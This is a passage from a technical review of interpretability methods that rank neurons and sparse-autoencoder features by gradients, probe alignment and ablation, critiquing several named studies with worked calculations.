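The slopes were spread over nearly the whole network, and the technical report concludes that no small set of "decisive" neurons controls a fact. The small circuits for verb agreement don't contradict this, because a neuron can have a large slope and still have no effect when reset, like neuron A in the five-neuron model. Raw slopes also depend on the arbitrary scale of each gated neuron, so their spread is weak evidence about how many neurons a model normally uses to recall a fact.

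### Slopes as inputs to a classifier

Zhao and colleagues also used the slopes as a probe. They assembled 22 multiple-choice tasks, from part-of-speech tagging to sentiment and factual questions, and all but one task had 8,000 examples. For every example, they computed the NeurGrad value of each neuron in Llama 2 7B separately for each candidate answer. They then selected neurons whose value was usually highest, or usually lowest, for the correct answer. To answer a new question, they counted one vote from each selected neuron.

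With a few worked examples in the prompt, this vote was right 64% of the time on average over the 22 tasks, compared with 51% for the model's own choice and 32% for guessing. Without worked examples, the vote averaged 59% and the model 45%. These results show that the slopes carry information about the label. They don't show that the slopes are a better guide to what the model computes, because the vote learned from thousands of labelled examples. In most tasks, 256 neurons or fewer gave the best result.

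A second classifier, a random forest of decision trees, scored exactly 100% on eight of the tasks. One was predicting the star rating of an Amazon review, where the model's own accuracy was 48%. A perfect score on new reviews is implausible because star ratings are so subjective. Decision trees with no depth limit can fit their training data perfectly, so the test set may have included training examples.

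Slopes should in principle combine sensitivity with decodability, because a neuron must both affect an answer and do so differently from one question to the next. For a last-layer neuron, however, the second part can come entirely from the activation. Suppose that "yes" and "no" share all the probability, and hold the final normalisation fixed. Then

∂p_yes/∂a_n = p_yes p_no (w_n·u),

where u is the unembedding column for "yes" minus the one for "no". The projection w_n·u is the same on every prompt, and p_yes p_no is always positive. After NeurGrad multiplies this by sign(a_n), the neuron's vote can change only if its activation changes sign. The classifier is then an activation probe that reads one bit per neuron.

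On a yes-or-no task about paraphrases, 97% of neurons had slopes of opposite sign for the two answers, and the correlation was −0.9996. The same formula explains this result, because when two probabilities add up to nearly 1, any change that raises one must lower the other by about the same amount. Zhao and colleagues instead take the result as a sign of strong polarity in the neurons.

A probe on ordinary activations did at least as well overall as the slope probe. On six of the tasks in four models, it was more accurate in 15 of the 24 comparisons, the slope probe in eight, and one was a tie. The slope probe did better in six of the eight comparisons on factual and commonsense questions, but never by more than 2.6 percentage points, on tests of about 1,000 questions. Zhao and colleagues didn't change the selected neurons to see whether task performance would change, and leave this for future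 work.

### Saturation

A local slope can badly misjudge a full ablation if the output has flattened out near the neuron's current activation. Suppose that the right answer and one rival share all the probability, and that the right answer's logit is 6 higher, so its probability is 0.9975. One neuron with an activation of 1 supplies 8 of this logit difference. Setting it to zero lowers the difference to −2 and the probability to 0.119, a drop of 0.878. The gradient predicts a drop of

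8 × 0.9975 × 0.0025 = 0.020,

which is more than 40 times too small. A neuron that supplies only 0.1 of the logit difference on a prompt where the probability is 0.5 would get a higher score, 0.025.

Using the logit difference as the output metric solves this problem, since the gradient with respect to the activation is then 8, but it doesn't help with saturation inside the network. An attention head also applies a softmax to scores that compare a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each token. When only one key changes, its attention weight follows the same curve as the probability in the example.

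Kramár and colleagues found many important queries and keys that attribution patching had ranked low for this reason in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. Their corrected method, AtP\*, puts the query or key from the other prompt into the head, recomputes the attention weights, and multiplies the change in those weights by their gradient. This handles the softmax exactly, so the linear approximation covers only what comes after it. The correction takes less compute than two extra forward passes for all queries and keys together, and it accounted for most of the improvement on their test prompts.

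The correction applies only to queries and keys. If an MLP neuron works by changing where a later head attends, its gradient still passes through the saturated softmax and can be far too small. Integrated gradients with enough steps would avoid this error. Another option is to take the gradient at the other end of the change, which is zero activation in the example. That gives an estimate of 0.84, close to the true value of 0.878.

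### Effects that cancel

The second failure comes from direct and indirect effects cancelling, as in neuron D, and it can occur even when they cancel only partly. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, so the total is 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, it gives −0.99, and the estimated total is 0.01, which makes the neuron look a tenth as important as it is.

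Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. It then adds up the absolute values of each neuron's estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one, because a neuron's estimate is zero when its own layer is blocked. A 32-layer model requires 32 extra backward passes, regardless of the number of neurons.

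Kramár and colleagues highlight three MLP nodes that moved up sharply in the ranking with GradDrop. The nodes' ratios of direct to total effect were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. If the direct and total effects have the same sign, then at a ratio of 12.2, overstating the indirect effect by 9% would reduce the estimated total effect to zero. At a ratio of 5.35, it would take a 23% overstatement. The node with a ratio of 0 has no direct effect, so any cancellation must be between different indirect paths.

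GradDrop also raises the scores of neurons whose effects do cancel, so its candidates still need to be checked by patching. Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the remaining components to put a statistical upper bound on the size of any effect the list missed. Self-repair can still mask a component's effect in this check.

Effects can also cancel across inputs, so Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values of their estimates. But they define a component's true contribution as the absolute value of its average effect. If a neuron raises the metric by 0.5 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 0.5 on the other half, its true contribution is zero but its estimate is 0.5. They accept this mismatch because it reduces the risk of missing a component. The estimate of 0.5 is also more useful to a researcher who wants to explain individual answers.

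### Value neurons and query neurons

*Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2023) scores a neuron's direct and indirect effects separately, without using gradients. It distinguishes value neurons, which directly raise the answer's probability, from query neurons, which help to activate value neurons.

The score for a value neuron is the increase in the answer's log probability when the neuron's output is added to the residual stream h at its layer:

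log p(answer | h + a_n w_n) − log p(answer | h).

Both probabilities come from applying the unembedding at that layer, as in the logit lens. When the contribution is small and the normalisation is fixed, the score is approximately a_n(w_n·u), where u is the answer's unembedding column minus the probability-weighted average of all the columns. The score is therefore a form of direct contribution.

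A query neuron's score is the dot product of its output with the input weights v_k of a value neuron k, which equals a_n(w_n·v_k). The factor w_n·v_k also appears in the indirect term of the gradient for a network with one later MLP. In the five-neuron model, E is a value neuron and B is a query neuron for E. D raises the output directly, but its output has a negative dot product with E's input weights. The value and query scores are never added, so neither shows that D's total effect on a class 1 input is zero.

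Yu and Ananiadou tested value neurons on TriviaQA questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. They used 1,350 questions for GPT-2 Large and 3,141 for the first Llama 7B model, all with the correct answer among the model's top ten predictions. For each question they selected ten MLP neurons, set their parameters to zero, and measured the average probability of the correct answer. The table shows six of the eight scores they compared. "Rank" is the answer's position among the tokens that the neuron's write vector promotes.

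| Score used to select ten neurons | GPT-2 Large | Llama 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No ablation | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Increase in log probability | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| Log probability from the neuron's output alone | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Size of activation divided by rank | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| 1 divided by rank | 5.8% | 18.1% |
| Length of write vector | 7.1% | 21.3% |
| Size of activation | 8.6% | 22.9% |

These results are good evidence for using the direct contribution instead of the projection alone. In Llama, removing neurons selected by rank, which uses only the write vector, lowered the probability of the correct answer by 3.4 percentage points. When the selection also took the activation into account, the probability fell by 8.5 points. The activation is no use by itself, since removing the most active neurons made the correct answer slightly more likely. Yu and Ananiadou suggest that many of those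 neurons promote competing words.

Changing the neurons selected by the best score had an even larger effect on a typical question than these averages indicate. In Llama, the mean log probability fell from −2.24 to −3.91, which means the geometric mean probability fell from 10.6% to 2.0%.

The comparison did not include a gradient score. When Zhao and colleagues later compared the log-probability score with the slopes they had measured, the correlation was 0.65 in Llama 2 7B and 0.11 in Llama 2 13B. The score measures a neuron's whole contribution, including the size of its activation, while a slope is the effect per unit of activation, so a low correlation doesn't show that ranking by the score leads to ablating the wrong neurons.

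All the important value neurons were in deep layers. Yu and Ananiadou found that attention heads in the middle and later layers mainly activate the MLP value neurons, and that MLP query neurons in shallow and middle layers mainly activate those heads. A ranking by direct contribution would therefore miss these query neurons, just as it would miss the plural-noun neurons at the subject of a sentence.

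Yu and Ananiadou report that intervening on 300 value neurons or 1,000 query neurons significantly changes the model's predictions. These counts don't show which kind matters more, partly because the two sets differ in size and partly because the paper also uses the word "neuron" for units inside attention heads. The query score covers only one step at a time, so a neuron that acts through a head and then through a value neuron needs two separate dot products, and the researcher has to choose which heads to follow before finding the neuron. A gradient includes all such routes at once, but with the errors from saturation and cancellation that AtP\* is designed to reduce.

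## A truth probe in Gemma 2: projection, gradient and their intersection

Yu and Ananiadou compared projection with direct contribution but didn't test the gradient. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues compared projection with the gradient in *Decodability is Not Causality* (September 2026). They ranked the same units by each score, then ablated the top units from each list, and the units near the top of both, to see how often the model changed its answer.

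Unlike the earlier cases, the study examines the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of neurons, and it projects them onto a probe's direction instead of the output direction.

### SAE features and a probe direction

The SAE approximates the residual vector h after layer 20 as a sum of learned directions:

h = Σ_i f_i d_i + b + e,

where f_i is the activation of feature i, d_i is its direction, b is a bias and e is the part of h that the SAE fails to reproduce. The direction d_i plays the part of a neuron's write vector, so with e held fixed the gradient score is d_i·g, where g is the output direction carried back to layer 20.

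The probe computes w·h, where w is its weight vector. No layers lie between h and the probe, so w·d_i is exactly the change in the probe's readout per unit of f_i. The projection in this study is therefore also a gradient, but of the probe's readout instead of the model's answer. The projection and gradient rankings agree to the extent that w and g point in the same direction.

SAE features are only partly analogous to neurons, because a separate network computes them from h, whereas Gemma computes its neurons itself. The features also don't capture anything in the reconstruction error e. Tiwari and colleagues encountered this problem with a second probe, which detects cheating in code written by Qwen3 8B. The SAE preserved only 26% of that probe's margin, so ablating features changed the probe's predictions on the reconstructed activations but hardly changed them on the real ones. For the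 truth probe in Gemma, they report a cosine similarity of 0.89 between the reconstructed and original activations, which doesn't show how much of the probe's signal survives.

The probe direction also differs from the output direction u. A feature with a large w·d_i may have no direct effect on the answer, and 21 layers follow layer 20. The study did not rank features by d_i·u, so it tests alignment with a probe rather than the direct projection used in the earlier sections.

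### Statements and an instruction to lie

Tiwari and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct 1,600 factual statements on subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical elements, and told it to answer incorrectly. The statements came in twelve sets, six of which were negated versions of the other six. The output metric is M = logit("True") − logit("False") at the last prompt token, and an answer counts as flipped if an ablation changes the sign of M.

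To find w, they regressed the layer 20 activations on two labels, whether the statement is true and whether it is negated, and kept the component for truth. This direction separates true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They rejected a logistic-regression probe because its top features depended on the penalty. Its training accuracy never fell below 98%, but its top 30 features under a strong penalty had an intersection over union of only 0.07 with its top 30 under no penalty.

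Regression also makes w easier to interpret, because w then describes how the activations change when a statement is true. By contrast, a fitted classifier can have large weights on a suppressor that only cancels noise.

They ranked features by |w·d_i| and by the mean of |∂M/∂f_i| over the prompts. A feature is "shared" if it is in the top K of both lists. To ablate a set of features, they subtracted f_i d_i from h for each one and let the later layers run. They also checked that the model still answered "True" or "False", which it did every time.

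### Flip rates for sets of 16

The top 16 features by projection and the top 16 by gradient have two features in common, and the two top-100 lists have 12 in common. The overlaps expected by chance are 0.02 and 0.61 features. The Spearman correlation over all features is only 0.10, but taking absolute values makes the agreement look weaker than it is. If the feature directions were evenly spread and g were the same on every prompt, a correlation of 0.10 would correspond to a cosine of about 0.4 between w and g.

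The table gives averages over five runs of 600 statements each. The readout shift is the relative change in w·h.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Probe readout shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation-aware mask | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Top 16 by projection | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Top 16 by gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The activation-aware mask gives each feature a weight between 0 and 1. The weights are fitted to reproduce the probe's margin from the products f_i(w·d_i) with as few features as possible. The mask uses direct contributions to the probe and no gradient. Only three of its top 16 features are in the top 16 by projection, yet it flipped almost three times as many answers as projection did. This matches the results for factual recall, where including the activation also greatly improved a ranking based on write vectors.

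For a held-out test, Tiwari and colleagues derived the probe and both rankings from half of the statements and ablated features on the other half. Ablating the shared set, now 28 features, flipped 12.2% of answers. Ablating 28 high-projection features from outside the shared set flipped 8.5%, and ablating random features flipped 1.0%. The order is the same, but the shared set leads the other high-projection features by only 3.7 percentage points, or about 30 statements in 800.

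The random control is easy to beat. SAE features are sparse, so a random set of 16 will rarely include many active ones, and removing inactive features does nothing. Jiang used a stricter control in a study of other probes, drawing 10,000 candidate directions and keeping the 200 that best matched the probe direction in energy, a measure of how much of the activation lies along a direction. A similar control here would show whether the shared features matter more than other equally active features.

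### Which way the answers flip

The flip rate is far more sensitive to features that push answers towards "False" than to those that push them towards "True". In a sample of 800 statements, the model originally answered "True" 710 times, despite the instruction to lie. Features that pushed every answer towards "False" could therefore flip up to 89% of the answers, while features that pushed every answer towards "True" could flip at most 11%.

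Removing the 16 shared features flipped 86 answers from "True" to "False" and four the other way. Tiwari and colleagues treat the consistent direction of the flips as evidence that the features have a causal role. However, most answers were "True" to begin with. If "True" and "False" answers had been equally likely to flip, we would still expect about 80 of the 90 flips to go from "True" to "False", only slightly fewer than the 86 observed.

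It also means the low flip rate for the gradient ranking could have another explanation. If removing the top 16 gradient features mostly raises M, a flip rate of 5.4% is about half the maximum and could reflect a large effect. The average change in M would show whether it does, but Tiwari and colleagues give the direction of the flips only for the shared set. The comparison with projection is better supported. Removing the shared set changed the model's next-token distribution by 0.11 nats of KL divergence, compared with 0.05 for the top 16 features by projection, and KL divergence doesn't depend on which answer gains.

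Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, which implies that about 74 of the 90 flips turned a correct answer into an incorrect one. Since the model was prompted to give incorrect answers, the ablation made it follow the instruction more often but did not make it more honest.

All of these results come from one model, one layer and one probe, and the effect varies widely across types of statement. In a balanced sample with 70 statements of each type, the shared set flipped 8.1% of the statements. The rate was 24% for statements about Spanish translations and 19% for statements about inventors, but zero for negated statements about inventors.

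### Why the intersection might work

Tiwari and colleagues say the intersection works because it keeps only features that are both active and aligned. But neither ranking includes the activation, and the gradient ranking has a correlation of just 0.07 with mean activation. A feature that never fires can rank high on both, as neuron A does in the five-neuron model, and the intersection would keep it.

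The study's measurements are also evidence against activity as the reason the shared set beats the projection ranking. Ablating the top 16 features by projection removes 13.9% of the residual vector's length, compared with 5.7% for the shared set, so the projection features are more active, in that they write more into the stream. Ablating them still flips fewer answers, presumably because later layers are less sensitive to what they write. Requiring a high gradient corrects for this.

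Activity could still explain the advantage over the gradient ranking. The probe direction comes from the model's activations on these statements, so features aligned with it are more likely to fire on the statements than features chosen for their gradient alone. But at least some of the top gradient features fire, since removing them shifts the probe's readout about as much as removing the shared set does. Reporting the mean activation of each set would test this.

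Opposite signs are another possible cause. Both rankings use absolute values, so a set can contain some features that push towards "True" and others that push towards "False". If two features both have an activation of 1, but one has a gradient of 2 and the other −2, both rank high, but removing them together leaves M unchanged in a linear model. Features that the probe and the model share may have more consistent signs on these prompts.

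The comparison also lacks a needed control. The top 100 lists share 12 features and the top 200 lists share 22, so a shared set of 16 must draw on roughly the top 130 of each ranking. The sets it is compared with are the top 16 of a single ranking. Tiwari and colleagues tested features that rank high only on projection, but not 16 features from the top 130 by gradient that rank low on projection. Without that test, we can't tell whether the second ranking helps or whether the very top of the gradient list is unusually poor.

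### The missing ranking

The obvious ranking to add is gradient times activation, the usual estimate of the effect of setting a neuron's activation to zero. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) already used it for SAE features when only one input was available.

Multiplying the two averages afterwards is not enough. For the average effect over prompts,

E[f_i ∂M/∂f_i] = E[f_i] E[∂M/∂f_i] + Cov(f_i, ∂M/∂f_i).

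*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) derives a similar decomposition for ablation and points out that the covariance can have either sign. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 and a gradient of 1 on half of the prompts, and an activation of 0 and a gradient of −1 on the rest. Its mean gradient is zero, but removing it lowers M by 0.5 on average. To capture this effect, one has to multiply activation by gradient on each prompt before averaging.

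Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, tested the product of gradient and activation in the same Gemma model, using an SAE at layer 9. They took reading-comprehension questions that the model answered correctly and set the top features for each question to zero. Zeroing the ten features with the highest product left 51% of answers matching exactly, compared with 92% for the ten most active features. Zeroing only the top feature left 80% and 95%, respectively.

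This shows that the gradient adds a lot to the activation. Shu and colleagues did not test the gradient alone, and they chose features separately for each question, which is easier than finding one set for a whole dataset. Their results still suggest that gradient times activation could do much better than the 5.4% for the raw gradient and might match or beat the intersection without a probe.

### Removing more shared features

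As Tiwari and colleagues removed more of the shared features in order of importance, the flip rate rose to 31% at 96 features and then fell to 10% when they removed all 126. The average margin followed the same course, falling from 2.28 to 0.10 and then recovering to 1.87. (The appendix calls this the probe's margin, but the discussion treats it as the difference between the model's two answers.)

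They attribute the recovery to low-ranked features that push in the opposite direction, and conclude that the features responsible for the effect are near the top of the ranking. The figures don't support that conclusion, because the last 30 features clearly matter too. Removing them raised the margin by 1.77, or 0.059 per feature, while removing the first 96 lowered it by 2.18, or 0.023 per feature. Both are net changes, so individual effects within each group may be larger.

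Some of the features in this larger set may also be there by chance. Tiwari and colleagues found 126 shared features by taking the top 1,024 of each ranking. Two unrelated rankings of 16,384 features would share 64 on average at that depth, about half the number found. Intersecting the top K features of each ranking is therefore selective only when K is small compared with √N, which is 128 here. At K = 128, chance alone gives one shared feature on average.

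### Through the probe's direction or around it

Tiwari and colleagues also removed the entire probe direction from the residual stream, which flipped 18.1% of answers. Removing the 16 shared features flipped 12.1%, so they conclude that these features account for two thirds of the direction's effect.

The shared set probably affects the answer mostly through the components of its features' directions that are at right angles to w, which later layers can read. Removing the direction w removes all of w·h, while removing the shared set changes w·h by only about 5%. If the shared features affected the answer mainly through w, removing them should flip far fewer answers than removing w. However, w·h may include a large constant, in which case a 5% change could be substantial compared with the difference between true and false statements.

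The 18.1% isn't an upper limit on what the model's representation of truth contributes either. After Jiang removed a single direction, refitted probes recovered their accuracy, so Gemma may hold the same information elsewhere. The figure shows that the direction affects some answers, but it doesn't measure how many answers depend on whether the model represents the statement as true.

### Intersections in other studies

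Intersecting two rankings is useful when each avoids the other's mistakes. It is less useful when both leave out the same quantity. It also discards any unit that scores very high on one list but only moderately on the other.

Intersecting two rankings has given mixed results in steering experiments. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) compared rules for choosing the SAE features used to push a model towards a desired output. One rule ranks features by the difference in mean activation between positive and negative examples, another by the difference in how often they fire, and a third takes the intersection. Across three tasks and two models, the intersection had the highest success rate of these three rules in three of the six comparisons. On sentiment in Llama 2 7B, it came last at 45%, against 60% for mean activation alone.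 Both scores use only activations, so their intersection adds no information about what later layers do.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored each feature on its input and its output. For the input score, they took the tokens that activated the feature most strongly and calculated what share of them were also among the 20 tokens its direction promoted most. For the output score, they amplified the feature on a neutral prompt and measured how probable those promoted tokens became. In Gemma 2, few features scored high on both.

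The features that scored high on both were not the best for steering. They tended to produce words that often accompany the intended word, such as "lenses" for a feature whose top token is "contact". Filtering by the output score alone worked better. At layer 20 of the instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter model, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546. Computing the output score already involves a small intervention, so it has an advantage over projection and gradient in predicting what steering will do.

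### Choosing neurons by alignment with a probe

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) select neurons by probe alignment alone in *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*. Their method, NeVA, steers a model towards one of ten human values, such as achievement or tradition. For each value, they train a linear probe at every layer and compute the cosine s_n between each MLP neuron's write vector and the probe direction. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they usually select the 3% of neurons with the largest absolute cosines in the middle layers, or about 430 per layer.

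During generation, they change each selected neuron's activation to

a_n(1 + sign(a_n) sign(s_n) β),

with β usually 0.9. If s_n is positive, an activation of 2 becomes 3.8 and an activation of −2 becomes −0.2. Both edits add 1.8 to the activation. In general, the edit adds β|a_n| in whichever direction increases the neuron's contribution along the probe, so every selected neuron pushes the residual stream towards the target value.

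The edits change the output. For achievement, they raised the share of answers that a language model judged to favour the value from 6% to 52%. An earlier method, which adds a probe direction to the residual stream, reached 28%. Editing the same number of random neurons barely changed the results, and Yang, Wang and colleagues conclude that their selected neurons play a functional role in expressing the value.

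The random control shows only that a larger push along the probe direction has a larger effect. A random neuron's write vector is nearly at right angles to that direction, so the same edit produces a much smaller push along it. Even if all write vectors in the layer pointed in random directions and had equal lengths and activations, the top 3% by absolute cosine would push about three times as far as a random selection. The control doesn't show that the model normally uses the chosen neurons to express the value, which ablating them would help test. It also doesn't show that a ranking by gradient or by activation times projection would choose worse neurons. To test that, one could apply the same edit to the neurons those rankings choose.

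NeVA also appears to affect other values less, but the measure gives lower scores to methods with stronger intended effects. It divides the unintended increase in a value by the increase the same method achieves when it targets that value. If achievement rose by 10 points as a side effect under both methods, the ratio would be 10/46 (0.22) for NeVA and 10/22 (0.45) for the earlier method. Some of the difference between the reported averages, 0.40 for NeVA and 0.67 for the earlier method, may therefore come from NeVA's larger intended effects.

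Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) used the same selection rule in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* to study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They chose the 256 MLP neurons whose write vectors had the highest cosine similarity with a toxicity probe, then set those neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 Medium and 17% in Mistral 7B, but only about 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2% in Gemma 2 2B.

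Alignment fails here because the cosine doesn't measure how much each neuron's activation changed. DPO made small changes to activations across the whole network, so the many weakly aligned neurons had a larger combined effect than the few strongly aligned ones. Adjusting the 256 neurons by hand might still make the model more or less toxic, as adjusting NeVA's neurons steers values, even though DPO mostly works through other neurons.

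## Audits that test many scores against ablation

Most of the studies so far checked one or two scores with a single kind of intervention. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) applied the same two ablation tests to seven rankings in five language models, from Llama 3.2 1B to Gemma 3 12B.

### Removing 30% of a model

They ranked the rows of the weight matrices in the attention and MLP blocks. Each row produces one number, and zeroing the row sets that number to zero. A neuron in a gated MLP has two rows of input weights, and zeroing either one sets the neuron's activation to zero, which is ordinary zero ablation. These input rows make up two thirds of the 1,376,256 rows in Llama 3.1 8B. Each of the others produces one number in the attention calculation or one coordinate of a block's output.

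The simplest rankings order rows randomly, by average absolute weight, or by average absolute output. Wanda adds up a row's absolute weights after multiplying each by the typical size of its input. Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the family of methods that includes RelP, both use gradients. The seventh ranking, a consensus, averages a row's positions in the LRP and integrated-gradients rankings.

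In the first test, Eswar and colleagues zeroed rows from the bottom of each ranking, which should do little damage if the ranking is good. In the second, they started from the top. They measured damage by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. The table shows the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B with 30% of its rows zeroed. The intact model has a perplexity of 10.6.

| Ranking | Lowest 30% zeroed | Highest 30% zeroed |
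| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 762,286 | 645,432 |
| Weight magnitude | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 |
| Wanda | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Mean activation | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| LRP | 830 | 8,320,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 98 | 1,400,000 |
| Consensus | 66 | 1,540,000 |

In the first test, the three rankings that use gradients (LRP, integrated gradients and the consensus) gave perplexities below 1,000 across the five models, while the other four gave at least 48,000.

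The second test is much less informative. Guessing evenly among Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 128,000, and every model in the last column does worse than that. Perplexity that high mostly reflects how confident the broken model is in its wrong answers. Eswar and colleagues subtract the first result from the second to get a "validity gap", which is largest for LRP, but nearly all of it comes from the last column. A random ranking should have a gap near zero, but in Gemma its gap was −3 billion.

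Part of the success in the first test comes from choosing the right layers. As a control, the researchers took the same number of rows from each layer as a given method had, but picked the rows at random. With integrated gradients' layer counts, random rows gave a perplexity of 1,301, compared with 98 for the rows the method chose. With LRP's layer counts, random rows gave 459, which is better than LRP's own 830. In this model, LRP's advantage over a random ranking came from its choice of layers, and its choice of rows within them made its result worse. This control is therefore more relevant than the main results for ranking neurons within a single layer.

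Which score works best also depends on how many rows are removed. In Gemma, zeroing the lowest 10% by Wanda or by mean activation left the perplexity at 19.0, the same as in the intact model, while integrated gradients raised it to 57. At 30%, integrated gradients did best, with a perplexity of 135, compared with 907,000 for Wanda and 188 million for mean activation. One possible explanation is that Gemma 3 12B has an image encoder, which does nothing when the input is text. The paper reports 499 weight matrices in Gemma's 38 blocks, whereas the other models have exactly seven per block, so the count may include the encoder. Wanda and mean activation would rank the encoder's inactive rows lowest, and removing them would not change the perplexity.

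How the scores compare also depends on the measure of damage. With 30% of its rows zeroed, Llama 3.1 8B had a perplexity about 900 times lower under LRP than under the random ranking. But its average accuracy on eight question-answering and language benchmarks was 29.2% with LRP, 31.6% with the random ranking and 38.3% with integrated gradients, compared with 67.1% for the intact model.

### Stable rankings that are wrong

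Researchers often trust a ranking more if it stays the same when they recompute it on other data. Eswar and colleagues tested this by scoring the rows of Llama 3.1 8B on 8 passages of text and again on 128. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.9998 for Wanda and 0.994 for mean activation, but only 0.965 for integrated gradients and 0.913 for LRP. Wanda and mean activation, the most stable of these four rankings, were the two that failed the first test. Wanda had the worst result on that test among the rankings that use data, though it and mean activation both did so badly that the order between them means little.

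A score that leaves out the rest of the network can easily be stable, because the weights don't change between samples and the average size of an input settles after a few passages. Weight magnitude uses no data, so its ranking is perfectly stable, yet it did even worse than Wanda. In the five-neuron model, mean activation would score neurons B and C equally on any sample, though only B affects the output.

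Instability limits accuracy. If scores from two independent samples correlate at r, neither can correlate with the true effect at much more than √r. LRP's r of 0.913 gives a limit of 0.96, which hardly restricts it. The audit does not show that unstable rankings are better, since LRP was the least stable of the three gradient-based rankings and did worst of the three in the first test. In the paper's second audit, on refusal of harmful requests, stability was also a poor guide to causal effect.

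### A ranking learned from the test

An audit of existing scores doesn't show how good a ranking could be. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, address this by training a ranking on the intervention used to judge it. Each neuron has a score s_n, which starts at zero. Every training step takes a pair of prompts, picks a random number k of neurons to keep, and computes a weight for each neuron,

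α_n = σ(s_n + c),

where σ is the logistic function and c makes the weights add up to k. The neuron's activation becomes α_n times the value it computes on the original prompt plus 1 − α_n times its value on the partner prompt. Gradient descent then changes the scores to raise the logit difference. Because k varies, a single order has to work for small sets and large ones.

The first training step is closely related to integrated gradients. All the weights have the same value t at that step, so all the neurons move together between their two values as t varies. Arora and colleagues prove that the average first step is proportional to a neuron's integrated gradient, weighted by 6t(1 − t) along the path, minus the mean over all neurons. Later steps recompute the gradient with the low-ranked neurons mostly replaced, so a neuron's score can depend on which others the ranking keeps.

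They compared rankings of MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B on four verb-agreement tasks and four arithmetic tasks. In each test, they kept the top-ranked neurons and patched all the others with their values from the partner prompt. The table averages the results over the eight tasks.

| Ranking | CPR | Compactness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Gradient times change | 1.49 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.47 | 0.60 |
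| Mask trained for one level of sparsity | 4.76 | 0.25 |
| Learned ranking, all set sizes equally likely | 6.22 | 0.56 |
| Learned ranking, small sets favoured | 3.90 | 0.62 |

CPR is the area under the curve of faithfulness against the share of neurons kept, where a faithfulness of 1 matches the intact model. Arora and colleagues criticize CPR because faithfulness has no upper limit and large sets dominate the area. Sets with more than a fifth of the neurons account for 80% of the area, and sets with less than a hundredth account for under 1%. A CPR of 6.22 means a typical kept set moves the logit difference about six times as far as the whole network does. A ranking can score this high by leaving out neurons that oppose the correct answer, but the result no longer describes how the intact model behaves.

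Compactness is the share of prompt pairs on which the correct answer still scores higher than the incorrect one, averaged over the logarithm of the set size. Going from 100 neurons to 1,000 therefore counts as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. This favors small sets that preserve the answer, which is closer to what researchers usually want from a circuit.

The CPR and Compactness columns lead to opposite conclusions about how much gradient methods could be improved. Their CPR is about a quarter of the learned ranking's. On Compactness, integrated gradients are ahead of the standard learned ranking and only 0.02 behind the version that favours small sets, with about the same number of backward passes. Training the standard version ten times as long raised its Compactness only from 0.56 to 0.58. A better training method might still find a better order, so 0.62 isn't a proven maximum, but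 there is little sign that integrated gradients miss much on this measure. The mask trained for one level of sparsity has more than three times the CPR of integrated gradients but less than half their Compactness.

Gradient times change, which uses a single slope, falls further behind on Compactness. The gap is small for verb agreement (0.62 against 0.68) and large for arithmetic (0.34 against 0.52), perhaps because saturation and other bends in the response matter more for arithmetic.

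### One component or many

Arora and colleagues ranked whole attention heads and MLP blocks across 12 combinations of model and task. Integrated gradients with ten steps produced better rankings than patching one component at a time, even though patching gives each component's exact effect. Integrated gradients had an average CPR of 1.30. Ranking components by the damage from replacing each one in the original run gave 1.15, while ranking them by the gain from restoring each one in the partner run gave 0.28, about the same as a random order.

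Combinations of components can produce this pattern. Suppose an answer needs two components together. Restoring either one alone does nothing, so both score zero, but removing either one loses the answer, so both score high. If either component is enough on its own, both score high when restored and zero when removed. Integrated gradients changes both components together and gives each half the credit in both cases. An exact measurement of one component can therefore be a poor guide to which set of components to keep.

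The results also depend on the replacement value. When Arora and colleagues set the discarded components to zero instead of patching them, the gradient methods that had done well did far worse. With zeroing, AttnLRP, a version of LRP that also sends credit through the attention weights, did much better than expected gradients, an estimate of integrated gradients that takes less compute. With patching, expected gradients had been ahead on Compactness for MLP neurons, at 0.60 against 0.54. Both results are valid, since zeroing, unlike patching, also removes whatever the model uses on both prompts.

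### Which token, and which readout

Ablating an SAE feature requires choosing a token. The usual choice is the token where the feature is most active, but which token that is depends on the SAE. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, measured the consequences by training six SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. All six started from the same weights, and each had one reasonable change to its training, such as a lower learning rate or a different order of texts, so a given feature meant roughly the same thing in all six.

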